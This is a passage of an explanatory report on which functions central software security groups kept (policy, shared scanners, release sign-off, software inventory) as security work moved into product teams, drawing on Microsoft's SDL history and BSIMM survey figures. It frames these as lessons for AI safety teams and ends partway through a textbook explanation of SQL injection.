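# What central software security groups kept after security work moved into product teams, and what this suggests for AI safety teams

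## Central security groups and the move of their work into product teams

A software security group (SSG) is the team inside a company that does or coordinates the work of securing the software the company writes. It deals with flaws in the product, such as a web form that lets an attacker read other people's records or a program that an attacker can take over with a malformed document. Most large companies also have a separate network security department, which defends the company's own machines and accounts. Some companies call their SSG application security, product security or DevSecOps (a compound of development, security and operations).

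Large software companies began to form central security groups in the early 2000s. Over the next two decades, the companies moved much of the groups' daily work to the developers of each product and to automated tools that check code as developers submit it. The central groups kept some of the work. AI developers now face a similar choice about their safety staff, and the change in security began long enough ago that they have a record of it to study.

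Work is "embedded" when the people who do it report to the product's manager, or when a tool in the product's build process does it. A function is "central" when people outside the product's reporting line do the work, set the criteria for it or can overrule the result. A central group may hold one of these three powers without the others.

### Why companies formed central groups

Microsoft first assigned just three program managers to review Windows, according to *The Security Development Lifecycle* (2010), a talk by Lipner, one of the company's security directors. The effort, named the Secure Windows Initiative, grew into a team that worked with one development group after another. Michael Howard, a member, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) that this went well but "simply wasn't scalable". Developers kept asking the same questions about code,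 so he and a colleague put the answers in a book and saved their own time for the hard cases.

In 2001 two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine), Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft products, and some customers began to reconsider using its web server. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all staff that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. He told them that when adding features competed with resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) included the full text of the memo and the suspicion that it was a public relations exercise.

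Whole product teams at Microsoft stopped normal development for "security pushes", in which they took training, reviewed old code and attacked their own software. Lipner later described the pushes as quick and effective but immature and ad hoc. In 2004 Microsoft replaced them with a standing procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), and made it mandatory for software that handles personal data, runs inside organisations or connects to a network.

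*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes Microsoft's process. At the start of a project, the product team asked the central security team for an advisor, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy". The advisor told the product team what conditions it would have to meet and remained its contact until release. During design, the product team did threat modelling, which meant listing what an attacker might want from each component, how the attacker might reach it and what would prevent that. Its developers then wrote the code, ran scanning tools over it, fed it malformed input to see what broke, and reviewed it by hand. A security push followed during beta testing. Two to six months before the software was complete, the central team carried out a Final Security Review, which for a major version included a penetration test (an authorised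 attempt to break in).

The central team also wrote the SDL, trained engineers and investigated flaws that outsiders reported in released products. It was deliberately small, because Lipner and Howard wanted product teams to keep the responsibility and resources for secure software. They wanted advisors to help teams solve their problems rather than solve the problems for them. So even at the company usually taken as the model of central control, product teams were doing most of the security work by 2005, though they had no power to write the procedure or conduct the final review of their own work.

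Other companies had built something similar. In 2008 Gary McGraw, Brian Chess and Sammy Migues, all from the security industry, began a study of large software security programmes. *Building Security In Maturity Model* (McGraw and Chess, 2009) describes interviews with executives at nine firms, whose programmes were on average a little over five years old. All nine had a sizeable SSG, with about one member for every hundred developers. The study became BSIMM, a recurring survey of companies' security activities. Its latest edition is Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026).

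McGraw explains the pattern more by management than by technology. In firms without an SSG, he writes in *You Really Need a Software Security Group*, developers say that security belongs to the network security department, and the network security department says that developers should write better code, so nobody does the work. His test is to ask who gets fired when the company has a software security failure, and who gets rewarded when it does well. A dedicated group gives both sides someone to hold responsible.

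This diagnosis seems right, but the evidence for his stronger claim, that an SSG is necessary, is weak. The researchers sought out firms with a reputation for doing software security well and did not compare them with firms that tried without an SSG. McGraw was also a consultant to such programmes.

### What moved the work outward

Central security groups never had enough specialists. Across the 130 firms in Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), about 3,600 members of software security groups (SSGs) served roughly 270,000 developers and 97,000 applications, or one specialist for every 75 developers and 27 applications. A specialist who spent two weeks on each application would need a year to cover them all, with no time for other work. David Weston, who began at Microsoft as a penetration tester on Windows, says he once assumed that a company could keep hiring security engineers until security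 improved. He came to think that this was impossible and would not solve the problem anyway, because a secure product depends on engineering that testers cannot supply from outside.

Faster releases made the shortage worse. A review that starts months before completion suits a product that ships on a disc every few years, but a cloud service has no completion date, and its developers may change it many times a week. By 2010 Microsoft had a second version of the SDL for such teams, which sorted requirements by how often a team had to meet them instead of by project phase. The most critical requirements applied in every sprint (a work cycle of a few weeks), some applied only once, and the rest went into "buckets". Black Duck reports that checkpoints that security staff designed for maximum assurance often caused unacceptable disruption to development processes that engineers had designed for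 speed.

Automated build systems, usually called pipelines, run a series of steps to compile, test and release each change to the code. A security check that runs as one of those steps takes a specialist some effort to write and almost none to repeat. Microsoft started with tools that find flaws. According to Lipner's talk, it later added tools that product teams used to record their own compliance with the SDL, and tools that helped the advisors help the teams. Microsoft also released a threat modelling tool whose stated purpose was to let any software architect do work that had previously required an expert.

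Cloud self-service went further, because an engineer who can create servers and pipelines without asking the IT department can also install security tools without asking the SSG. Migues said in Dark Reading's *BSIMM10 Emphasizes DevOps' Role in Software Security* that developers will do their own security where the security team is too slow. So the central group delegated some of the work that moved to product teams, but developers took some of it themselves because they were tired of waiting. The difference matters when judging the result, because a group can attach conditions to a task it delegates.

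Many firms also appointed security champions, developers, testers or similar staff in product teams who act as local contacts for security. Older BSIMM reports call them collectively the "satellite". The firms in the 2023 report had about 7,500 champions, twice the number of SSG members. Champions may resemble Microsoft's security buddies, who reported to the central team, but champions report to the product's manager. When a security fix conflicts with a launch date, a champion therefore has to argue with the person who writes their performance review.

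In *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, Weir, Migues and Williams looked for a decline in the central group's role in twelve years of BSIMM data and did not find one. In the later years, SSGs carried out more activities to support developers, and developers carried out more security activities themselves. The paper concludes that many firms are moving from a central team as sole arbiter towards shared or federated responsibility.

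Weir and colleagues decided once, for each activity in the BSIMM list, whether it was SSG work, and applied that label to every firm. If developers at some firm had taken over an activity labeled as SSG work, the count would not have changed. The data can therefore support the claim that firms kept doing the things SSGs typically do, but they are weaker evidence about who did them.

### Two origins and a common destination

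Black Duck describes two kinds of firm in the BSIMM data. In the first, executives set up the software security group in a corporate department, for example under a chief information security officer. The group worked on software security full time and had a mandate to set policy for the whole organisation. It then extended its reach through tools and champions. Banks, insurers and healthcare firms took this approach most often.

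In the second kind, the SSG began with engineers. A few senior architects, working on security part time, hardened configurations, wrote coding standards and added security tools to a single project's pipeline. Other projects copied them. The architects then got a chief technology officer or head of engineering to set up a central function inside the engineering organisation, which at first governed mostly by peer pressure. This kind was more common at technology and cloud companies.

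According to Black Duck, both kinds of programme usually ended up with a dedicated central SSG whose job was to make sure that security work happened across all the company's software. Nearly every programme more than a couple of years old had become top-down, including those that engineers had started for engineers. This runs against the expectation that embedding security work in product teams dissolves the central group, but the evidence for it is limited. Black Duck says that BSIMM does not directly measure how programmes are built or how they evolve, so the claim rests on the assessors' experience with some 270 organisations. A company must also have an SSG before it can take part in the survey, so firms whose engineers never formed a central group, or let one lapse, would mostly be missing.

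More recently, engineering teams have started their own security work, often alongside an older corporate group and sometimes at odds with it. In response, Black Duck widened its definition of an SSG in the 2020 edition to include groups that are entirely corporate, entirely within engineering, or a mixture.

A "central" group can therefore sit in quite different places on an organisation chart. In about half of the 130 firms in the 2023 report, the executive nearest to the SSG was a CISO. In others it was a chief technology officer or another technology executive, who may also be responsible for shipping the products. An SSG under that kind of executive is still outside each product's reporting line, but the two lines meet sooner, at a person with a stake in the release date. Lipner and Howard preferred the security team to be inside the software development organisation, because it had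 to be constantly available and trusted with sensitive plans. They asked only that someone outside the product team do the final review.

### Who holds code scanning?

The organisation chart does not settle who controls a particular function, because most functions have several parts. Code scanning is a good one to take apart. A scanner reads source code without running it and flags patterns that tend to cause flaws, such as an instruction that copies input into memory without checking its length. Four questions sort out who holds it:

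- Who chooses the tool and its rules?
- Who runs it?
- Who fixes the flaws it finds?
- Who may waive a rule and let the code through?

GitHub, the code-hosting company, published an account of its practice in 2025. A central team, Product Security Engineering, manages the scanner. Most of the company's more than 10,000 repositories (each holds the code for one project) get a standard set of rules, and a few get extra rules that the central team has written for GitHub's own code. One of these extra rules detects new entry points to the service that lack a required access check.

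Suppose a developer writes an entry point and forgets the check. When she submits the change, the scanner runs automatically and posts a comment about the missing check. Her reviewer sees the comment, and she adds the missing lines. No security specialist has looked at her code. The scanning and fixing happen within the product team's normal work, while the central team chooses the rules and can change them quickly. When one new rule raised too many false alarms, the central team withdrew it in under fifteen minutes without changing the product's code. Microsoft divided the work in much the same way in 2005, when the SDL required scanning and product teams did it.

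The fourth question is harder to answer from outside. GitHub's central team gives some rules, including the access-check rule, a low severity, so their alerts appear but do not stop the change. The developer in the example could have ignored the comment. GitHub does not say who may let a change through when an alert does block it. Black Duck describes a formal process among the firms in BSIMM. A project must meet criteria approved by the SSG or go through a defined process for an exception. Before release, a risk owner outside the SSG (the manager accountable for the harm the product may cause) signs to accept the remaining risk.

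People can also waive a rule without calling it a waiver. A product team can reclassify a finding as harmless, which is why Microsoft's Final Security Review rechecked bugs that had been filed as security problems and then downgraded. A team can also switch the rule off. Black Duck warns against disabling nearly all of a scanner's rules to keep up with the pipeline. If the product team controls the scanner's settings, it can exempt itself permanently without recording an exception, even if the policy requires approval. A company that says it has "moved scanning to the developers" has usually answered the second and third questions, but how much independent control is left depends on the first and fourth.

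The same questions apply to every other function a security group performs: who sets the method, who does the work, who acts on the result and who can grant an exception. The following sections use these questions to examine policy and shared tools, penetration testing, release authority, incident response and offensive research. For each function, the aim is to identify which parts stayed outside the product's reporting line after companies moved the daily work into product teams.

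## What the BSIMM surveys show about what stayed central

Almost all the numbers on software security groups come from BSIMM. Weir and colleagues analysed its raw records up to 2020, which covered 322 assessments of 211 companies, and knew of no similar study of that size. BSIMM's founders wanted companies to be able to compare their programmes. They did not design the survey to find out who inside a company is responsible for a function, so using its percentages for that purpose requires some care.

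### How an assessment works

A company pays for its own assessment. Assessors interview about 20 people, usually the head of the SSG, some of its members, and people in development who do security work or have to follow the security rules. Weir, Migues and colleagues estimate in *Infiltrating Security into Development* that an assessment takes about one month of a consultant's time.

The assessors check whether a company does each activity on a list, which had 126 entries in BSIMM14, the 2023 edition. According to Black Duck, they give credit only if the activity covers enough of the organisation, is formal enough to be repeatable and goes deep enough to manage the risk. A company's score is the number of activities that earn credit. Scores in BSIMM14 ran from 12 to 100, and the published counts imply an average of about 46. An activity's observation rate is the share of companies that got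 credit for it.

A BSIMM adoption rate shows that a function exists and that the central software security group (SSG) has some part in it, but it seldom shows who does which part of the work. This is because Black Duck defines an activity as something the SSG carries out "or facilitates". For example, 65% of firms in BSIMM14 used penetration testing tools in-house. A firm gets the same credit whether the SSG runs the tools against every product or product teams run them and the SSG picked the tools and answers questions.

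Successive editions also share most of their data. For BSIMM14, Black Duck added 23 firms and dropped 23 others whose records had become too old. Assessors had measured only 32 of the 130 firms in the previous twelve months. Each rate therefore combines several years of practice, and a change of two percentage points between editions can reflect a difference of only two or three firms. Growth percentages can also mislead when few firms are involved. Black Duck reports 60% growth in one year for building security rules and decisions into the development pipeline, but this was an increase from five firms to eight.

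Firms choose whether to take part, and only those with an SSG can, so the survey cannot show whether companies keep their SSGs. The participants are also unusual companies. Weir and colleagues checked 107 that had agreed to be named and found that 55 were among the world's 2,000 largest public companies. Nine of the sixteen members of SAFECode, an industry body for secure software, had taken part. The results probably hold for other medium and large companies that have a central group, but the researchers see no justification for generalizing further.

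Black Duck, which sells security tools and assessments, also has a commercial interest in BSIMM, which McGraw, in *BSIMM*, now calls a Black Duck "offering". This interest seems more likely to affect the advice than the counts, since a client who wants a benchmark gains little from a flattering one. In its brochure for the service, *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, Black Duck tells companies without a software security programme that "you need one". A survey of companies that all have such a programme cannot support that claim. The records that Weir and colleagues analysed also cannot show that firms with higher scores have safer software, because they cover company details and activities but not breaches.

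### Rates for the main functions

The Black Duck brochure reprints the full scorecard of BSIMM15, the 2025 edition. The table sets its figures beside those of BSIMM14.

| Activity | BSIMM14, 2023 (130 firms) | BSIMM15, 2025 (121 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Have security checkpoints and rules for them | 91% | 90% |
| Enforce the checkpoints and track exceptions | 55% | 60% |
| Require security sign-off before release | 59% | 57% |
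| Have a software security policy | 78% | 78% |
| Create an incident response function or work with one | 90% | 92% |
| Use external penetration testers | 88% | 86% |
| Have a research group that develops new attack methods | 15% | 20% |
| Run security awareness training | 58% | 51% |

Nearly all of these firms have checkpoints, policy, incident response and external testing, and the share with each hardly changed. Checkpoints and incident response were also among the five activities that varied least between industries in BSIMM14.

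However, a firm gets credit for incident response even if its SSG only works with a response team outside the group, so the 92% does not mean that 92% of SSGs run incident response. External penetration testers are independent of both the product team and the central group. The rate for external testing shows that firms buy it, but not who hires the testers, chooses their targets or reads the report. Policy and checkpoints are better evidence of central control, because a rule that applies to every product needs an author who does not belong to any one product team.

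Having a checkpoint is also much more common than enforcing one. In BSIMM14, 118 firms had checkpoints and 71 got credit for enforcing them and tracking exceptions, so at least 47 had checkpoints without that credit. In BSIMM15, the figure was at least 37. Black Duck links the growth in enforcement to pipeline automation. Enforcement also varied widely by industry, from 20% of healthcare firms to 75% of financial technology firms, though those groups had only ten and twelve members. Anyone judging a company's claim to have security gates should ask for its log of exceptions, since an empty log means either that no exception has ever been needed or that the gate isn't enforced.

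Sign-off before release has remained a majority practice without becoming more common. Research groups are rare, but Black Duck reports two years of marked growth after almost none between BSIMM9 and BSIMM12.

Black Duck's (2026) announcement of BSIMM16, which covers 111 firms, mainly describes changes in firms' practices. Black Duck reported that the framework itself did not change, for the first time in the survey's history. The trends it highlights include no shift in checkpoints, sign-off or policy. Streamlining the way outsiders report flaws grew by more than 40%, which Black Duck attributes to European and American regulation. Awareness training had started to recover after years of decline.

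### Who leads design review

In a design review, specialists examine a system's plan for weaknesses that careful coding would not remove, such as a service that trusts any request from inside the company's network. BSIMM has one activity for an SSG that leads design reviews and another for engineering teams that lead architecture analysis, which is the same kind of work under a more formal process. Comparing the two comes close to directly measuring whether this work stayed central.

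BSIMM15 assessors credited the central SSG with leading in 40 of the 121 firms (33%) and engineering teams in 20 (17%). In the other firms, they credited neither.

Those two figures cover at most 60 firms, even if no firm counted in both. At least 61 firms, half of the pool, got credit for neither, so the most common result was that nobody led deep design review in a form an assessor would recognise. Most of these firms probably do some review, because 82% of all firms got credit for the more basic activity of reviewing a product's security features. But only 31% of all firms had a defined process for architecture analysis.

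Earlier figures suggest that both models have become more common. Weir and colleagues found that the SSG led design review in 22% of companies assessed between 2015 and 2020, and their companion study found that architects led the analysis in 7% of assessments. The ratio has therefore fallen from about three to one to two to one. This may be partly due to wording, since the older label named software architects and the newer one names engineering teams, a wider group. Black Duck reported that SSG leadership fell in BSIMM13 after years of growth, then recovered slightly.

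Industry makes a large difference. Among the technology firms in BSIMM14, the SSG led the analysis at 41% and engineers led it at 33%. Among financial firms, the figures were 23% and 9%. Black Duck suggests that many technology firms ship products whose software and hardware must fit closely, so design flaws are expensive to fix later and engineers have more reason to look for them. Technology firms were also more than twice as likely as financial firms to offer the SSG as a mentor for engineers' own analysis (21% against 9%). Engineers seem to take over this work where they already have the knowledge and their own reason to do it, though even there the central group often leads.

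### What firms had first and what they added

Because the pool changes, differences between editions can reflect firms changing their practice or firms joining and leaving. Following the same firms gives a cleaner comparison. In BSIMM14, 18 firms had been through at least three assessments, with an average of 52.8 months between the first and the third. The table shows how many of those firms got credit at each assessment.

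| Activity | First assessment (of 18) | Third assessment (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Security checkpoints | 16 | 17 |
| Incident response | 16 | 17 |
| External penetration testers | 16 | 18 |
| Security feature review | 16 | 18 |
| Awareness training | 11 | 12 |
| Software security policy | 7 | 13 |
| Sign-off before release | 7 | 12 |
| Published security process | 6 | 18 |
| Enforced checkpoints with tracked exceptions | 5 | 10 |
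| Security champions | 5 | 13 |
| Mentors for code review tools | 3 | 15 |
| Security material for new staff | 2 | 13 |
| Attack research group | 0 | 0 |

These firms began with ways to find flaws and respond to them. At the first visit, nearly all had outside testers, a response function and some kind of checkpoint. Over the next four years or so, they wrote down their rules and equipped other people to do the work. Twelve firms started publishing a security process, and twelve appointed mentors to help developers with scanning tools. The number with champions rose from five to thirteen.

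In many of these firms, written policy, sign-off and enforced checkpoints were absent or too weak to earn credit at the first assessment, and grew in the same years as the champions and mentors. Central groups in these firms therefore built or strengthened these controls while handing out security work, rather than simply keeping powers they already had. This makes sense because a group that does all the reviews itself can rely on its members knowing the standards, but once several hundred developers do the reviews, it has to write the standards down and needs a way to notice when a team ignores them. The survey does not establish that either change caused the other, but it gives little support to the idea that firms dismantled central rules as they spread security work.

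A larger group changed in much the same way. Among the 49 firms with at least two assessments, which include the 18, the number with a policy rose from 21 to 40 between the first and second assessments, and the number with champions rose from 13 to 37. The number with checkpoints rose from 42 to 45.

These results should be treated with caution because they come from only 18 firms, all of which valued the survey enough to pay for it three times. The survey also gives each firm a list of what it is missing. All 18 firms raised their scores, by an average of 71%, and some of that increase must come from working through the list. Net figures also don't show when firms moved in opposite directions. In the companion study by Weir and colleagues, mandatory code review was among both the five developer activities that firms most often adopted between assessments and the five they most often dropped.

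Even so, coaching through the survey would make every activity more common, so it does not explain why some were there from the beginning, or why none of the 18 firms had added a research group after more than four years.

### The size of the central group

The available ratios don't show the central group shrinking relative to the number of developers, as it should have if embedding security work had made the group redundant.

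The nine firms in the 2009 study had about one SSG member for every hundred developers. For the 30 firms in the second edition, McGraw, Chess and colleagues, in *Software [In]security*, reported an average group size of 21.9, a median of 13, and a ratio of just over one member per hundred developers. The third edition's results, carried on InformIT in 2011, showed about two per hundred, with firms ranging from 0.05 to 10. The BSIMM14 totals work out to 1.3 per hundred.

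Later editions are less useful. For BSIMM15, Synopsys, the survey's previous owner, reported 11,100 security professionals and 270,000 developers, the same rounded totals as for BSIMM14, where the 11,100 included champions. The BSIMM16 announcement lists 223,700 developers but gives no number for SSG members.

The ratio of SSG members to developers has stayed between roughly one and two per hundred for as long as anyone has published it. The method of averaging probably accounts for some of the movement within that range. Dividing total members by total developers gives most weight to the largest firms, while averaging each firm's ratio lets small firms raise the figure. For example, a company with 40 developers and one security specialist has a ratio of 2.5 per hundred. The lowest-scoring fifth of firms in BSIMM14 had 3.8 SSG members per hundred developers, close to three times the overall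 figure.

The typical group is small. Using the latest assessment of each of the 211 companies up to 2020, Weir and colleagues found that the median group had six people and the median company had 800 developers. A tenth of the groups had one member or fewer, and a tenth had 35 or more. The median group was smaller than in 2010, probably more because of which companies joined the survey than because companies cut staff. Among companies assessed more than once, groups grew substantially between 2016 and 2018 and then, if anything, shrank slightly.

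Weir and colleagues also examined what correlates with the number of activities an SSG carries out. Across 190 assessments since 2015, that number rose with the combined number of SSG members and champions (taken on a logarithmic scale), with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation was 0.56 for SSG members alone and 0.49 for developers. The number of developers per SSG member had almost no relation to SSG activity (−0.14). The paper mistakenly describes the strongest of these results as explaining 69% of the variation. The share explained is the square of the correlation, or about 48%. The link is still strong, and it suggests that the absolute number of specialists matters more than the ratio that managers usually ask about. A company needs some minimum number of people to run a policy process, a training programme and a tool service, however few developers it has.

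### Champions and scores

Black Duck calls the value of security champions the oldest insight in the BSIMM data. In BSIMM14, 80 of the 130 firms had champions, with an average of 93 per firm and a median of 40. Firms with champions scored 25% higher on average than firms without. Champions were also more common among the highest-scoring firms than the lowest-scoring ones, though Black Duck gives two sets of figures for this, more than 80% against 20% and, a page later, 88% against 38%.

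It is hard to say how much of this gap is due to the champions. With an average score of about 46, a 25% gap is about ten activities. Three activities on the list are about champions themselves (creating the group, training it and finding new members), so having a champions programme may by itself account for up to three of the ten. Older security programmes also have higher scores and are more likely to have champions. Among firms assessed more than once, 78% had champions, compared with 52% of firms on their first assessment. Black Duck says it does not have enough data to separate cause from effect.

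At least in these firms, champions did not simply replace the central group. Firms with champions got more credit in all twelve of BSIMM's practice areas, including governance, which is mostly the central group's work. Firms also start and drop champions groups more easily than SSGs. Weir and colleagues found that many firms created or abandoned a champions group between assessments, but the survey could not have recorded a firm that gave up its SSG for good.

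### Which activities count as central

In *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, the paper that looked for a decline in the central role and did not find one, Weir and colleagues first had to decide which activities belong to an SSG. They settled on 73 of the 121 then on the list. Their allocation is the nearest thing to a map of the central group's territory:

- in governance (strategy, policy and training), 31 of 35 activities;
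- in intelligence (attack knowledge, design patterns and standards), 23 of 28;
- in the work on each product (design review, code review and testing), 11 of 30;
- in deployment (penetration testing, operating environment and handling of flaws), 8 of 28.

On this reading, the SSG owns the rules and the knowledge, while product and operations teams do most of the direct work on the code. Of the 73 activities, 63 serve developers at least in part. Only one, the research group that develops new attack methods, serves nobody outside the SSG.

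The experts who made this classification found it difficult. Two of them sorted the activities independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They got 0.51, which the companion study calls surprisingly low. One reason was that they had not settled how to treat work that an SSG does together with developers, and some activity descriptions do not specify who does the work. They agreed to leave such shared work out of the developer list, sorted again and reached 0.89. Since even people who know the survey this well disagreed at first about who does what, a percentage alone is not enough to settle the question.

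With the categories fixed, the paper compared 2015–16 with 2019–20. The SSG activities that grew most were about rules and preparation. The share of firms with a board to review security standards rose from 27% to 52%. Standard security terms for supplier contracts and security material for new staff each gained 25 points, and published security standards gained 18. The largest fall, of 11 points, was in keeping a list of the company's most common bugs, and code review by the SSG fell by four. Most of the other falls were two points or less, which is too small to interpret. The paper therefore recommends that the SSG leave the technical side of security to product teams, supported by champions, and concentrate on matters that span the organisation. It predicts that SSG members will need negotiation and teaching more than deep knowledge of vulnerabilities. That fits the growth figures better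 than it fits the later rise in research groups, which need that knowledge.

*Infiltrating Security into Development* uses the same records to study the 43 activities that the researchers assigned to developers, testers and operations staff. Use of these activities showed no steady trend before 2015 and rose afterwards. Use of activities that prevent flaws roughly doubled, and use of those that detect flaws rose by 30%. Less common activities tended to cluster around particular jobs, such as software architect or release engineer, and the authors infer that people in those jobs drive adoption as much as the SSG does. Embedded security work may therefore spread through professions rather than by order from the centre.

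The companion study also reports a reduced "policing role" for security professionals. It bases this on the five activities firms most often dropped, three of which the SSG enforced on developers (secure coding standards, installation guides and mandatory code review). Later BSIMM editions make this conclusion look premature. Mandatory code review appeared in 35% of assessments in 2015–20, then at 57% of firms in BSIMM14 and 62% in BSIMM15. Enforced checkpoints rose from 43% to 55% and then 60% over the same periods. More likely, firms gave up policing that took a specialist's time and kept or added policing that a pipeline could apply.

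### Awareness training, a central function that shrank

Security awareness training is a general course on why software security matters and what the common mistakes are. It began as a standard duty of the central group, and McGraw and Chess found it at all nine firms in 2009. The share of firms offering it fell to 64% in 2019–20, 58% in BSIMM14 and 51% in BSIMM15.

Part of the fall comes from the changing pool of firms. The first nine had a reputation for doing security well, and no later group was likely to match them. Among the 49 firms with repeat assessments, the number running an awareness course rose from 27 to 31. But the changing pool cannot explain the whole fall, because the newcomers arrived with checkpoints and outside testers. For some reason, firms now set up security programmes without an awareness course but hardly ever without a checkpoint.

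The most likely reason is that substitutes for the course became available. The share of firms with open channels where developers could ask specialists questions rose from 22% in BSIMM14 to 31% in BSIMM15, and Black Duck's announcement of BSIMM16 reports a further 29% increase. Black Duck says the more mature firms are moving from classroom courses to guidance that appears in developers' own tools when they need it. For example, a developer who is about to write a database query gets a warning and a safe pattern to copy, and doesn't have to remember the pattern from a course. The central group may well have written that pattern, in which case it still supplies the content it used to teach in the classroom.

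Training was also easier to give up than sign-off. Little is lost if teaching moves into the product team or a tool, because a product manager has no particular interest in keeping developers ignorant, but the same manager does have an interest in how a release decision turns out. This is an interpretation that the survey data can't be used to test, but it fits the rates better than the simpler view that central tasks stay central. Several other specialist tasks declined in the year before BSIMM14, when Black Duck says economic conditions led firms to cut expensive expert work that was hard to automate. Firms keeping a list of the most likely attacks fell by 31%, and firms describing attacks tied to particular kinds of attacker fell by 25%. Weir and colleagues had classed both tasks as the SSG's own.

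## Policy, standards and shared tools

Most rules in a software security policy start as requirements from outside the company. Privacy law restricts what a product may do with personal data, and contracts with the card industry set conditions for taking card payments. Other rules come from flaws that attackers or testers have found in the company's products. If each product team worked through these rules alone, a company with fifty products would interpret the same law fifty times, probably with several different results.

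Most firms in BSIMM14 had one central team that read these demands together, removed duplicates and conflicts, and recorded which control in the software satisfied which clause. According to Black Duck, the legal, risk or product management department may run this work instead of the SSG, which then contributes its knowledge of software.

### From a contract to a build rule

Suppose a company's products accept card payments, and its contract with the card industry restricts how it may store card numbers. The central group writes a short policy that no product may store card numbers outside the company's payment service. The policy leaves out the technical detail. Black Duck holds that a rule is policy only if it is mandatory and enforced.

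A technical standard then specifies how engineers should comply. In this example, it names the payment service and requires developers to hold card numbers in a special data type instead of ordinary text. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a book by Google engineers, recommends such types for sensitive data because they can stop a program from leaking the value, for example into a log file. Product engineers have the most influence at this stage. In one review process that Black Duck describes, a spokesperson for each proposed standard must show that it meets its goal and get approval from the people it affects.

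Finally, the central group adds a rule to the build system that rejects any change handling a card number as ordinary text. Black Duck advises keeping this kind of check objective, so that nobody debates whether an attacker could exploit the code. The rule will sometimes reject harmless code, but the build system can apply it thousands of times a day without a specialist.

The product team still decides whether to accept card payments, how the checkout works and how to rewrite a rejected change. But only someone outside the team can exempt its product from the rule.

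Written security standards are much more common than builds that enforce them. In BSIMM14, 94 of the 130 firms had security standards, but only four rejected code for breaking secure coding standards. These figures overstate the gap, because the second covers only rules about how to write code in a particular language, and more than half of the firms could hold up a release over a failed code review.

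Enforcing rules through software can also fail, because people may stop reading a rule once it exists only as a setting in a tool. If the payment service changes its name and nobody updates the rule, every build will pass and the rule will protect nothing. Black Duck therefore wants automated policy to stay in a form that people can read, audit and edit, and wants someone to keep verifying that the criteria are accurate and the automation works. Product teams have little reason to check, since a broken rule causes them no trouble.

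### The US self-attestation form

For a few years, the US government gave its software suppliers a reason to keep policy in one place. A 2022 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain a self-attestation from software producers, which is a company's own statement that it followed certain secure development practices. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that suppliers made this statement on a "Common Form" that the government's cybersecurity agency had developed. The company is responsible if the statement is false, so someone has to check that it matches what the product teams do.

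OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), its director, Vought, called the old rules "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form, and they may write contracts that require suppliers to provide, on request, a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product. Each agency must keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware, and now sets its own assurance policy. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

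Removing this rule did not necessarily remove the work. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for sellers, because an ad hoc approach replaces one standard process. A company that sells to ten agencies may now get ten different sets of questions. If so, it needs a central record of its practices more than it did when all agencies used one form, though the penalty for not having such a record is less clear.

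Black Duck attributes the growth in SBOMs in BSIMM16 to the American self-attestation requirements, which OMB withdrew in the same month that Black Duck's report was published. The next edition could show whether firms keep up this central task without the rule, though growing European demand will make the test imperfect. Dag Flachet, co-founder of the security company Codific, told ReversingLabs, a vendor of supply chain security tools, that EU rules now require anyone selling in the EU to produce SBOMs.

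### Owning a scanner and keeping the inventory

Under GitHub's division of labour, a central team manages the scanner and developers fix what it finds. The central team has more to do than choose a product. One scanner may not support every programming language the company uses. Different scanners may describe the same flaw differently, so someone has to convert the results to common terms before counting them. The central team also writes custom rules for the company's own code and switches off checks that don't apply to it.

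It makes sense to do this tuning centrally because, if forty product teams use the same scanner, they will all meet the same false alarm, and one correction fixes it for all of them. A team that tunes the scanner alone may also be tempted to silence an alarm that is correct but inconvenient. Day-to-day help can come from people closer to the product teams. Black Duck describes mentors who show developers how to configure a scanner and interpret its results, and says that security champions often do this well.

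A company-wide software inventory is harder to delegate to product teams than a scanner, because no product team needs one for its own purposes. The inventory tracks every piece of software from creation to retirement, including the security work done and still due. When researchers announce a serious flaw in a common component, the company has to find out within hours which of its products use that component. Flachet gives the example of Log4j, a logging component that had such a flaw.

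Product teams supply much of the data. In the method Black Duck describes, a member of each team answers a short questionnaire about who uses the application and how it runs, and the SSG turns the answers into a high, medium or low risk rating. The rating helps determine how much testing the application gets, so a team that wants less testing has a reason to understate the risk. Black Duck warns that such questionnaires are easy to game and recommends spot checks.

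The other difficulty is software that nobody registered, such as a service that an engineer set up at a cloud provider without telling anyone. A scanner dashboard can show that every known project passes while the riskiest one is missing from the list. A central group can find such services by querying the cloud provider's records and probing the company's systems from outside. Only 32 of the 130 firms in BSIMM14 had a tracking system that covered all their software, which is low given that other central controls depend on it. According to Black Duck, SSGs rely more on central reporting as security activities become more distributed, so moving work into product teams makes the inventory more necessary.

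### SQL injection at Google, from review to library

Google's handling of a flaw called SQL injection shows how far a central tool can replace work by a central team. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. SQL injection happens when a program pastes a user's text into a command and the database treats part of that text as instructions.

Google's book gives the example of a password reset page. The program sets a new password in the database for the account whose reset token (a secret code sent to the user) matches the text in the request. An attacker enters `' or username='admin` as the token, which closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition. The database then looks for an account with an empty token or the username "admin", and changes the administrator's password to the one the attacker chose.

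Programmers have long known the remedy, which is to write the command with a placeholder and send the user's text separately, so that the database never treats it as an instruction. It is hard to get everyone to do this every time. If a company has only a written guideline, it has to teach the rule to every developer, and its security reviewers have to read all the application code to check that developers followed it. According to Google's book, reviewers also tend to drift from hundreds of routine checks towards more interesting problems, such as new classes of attack.

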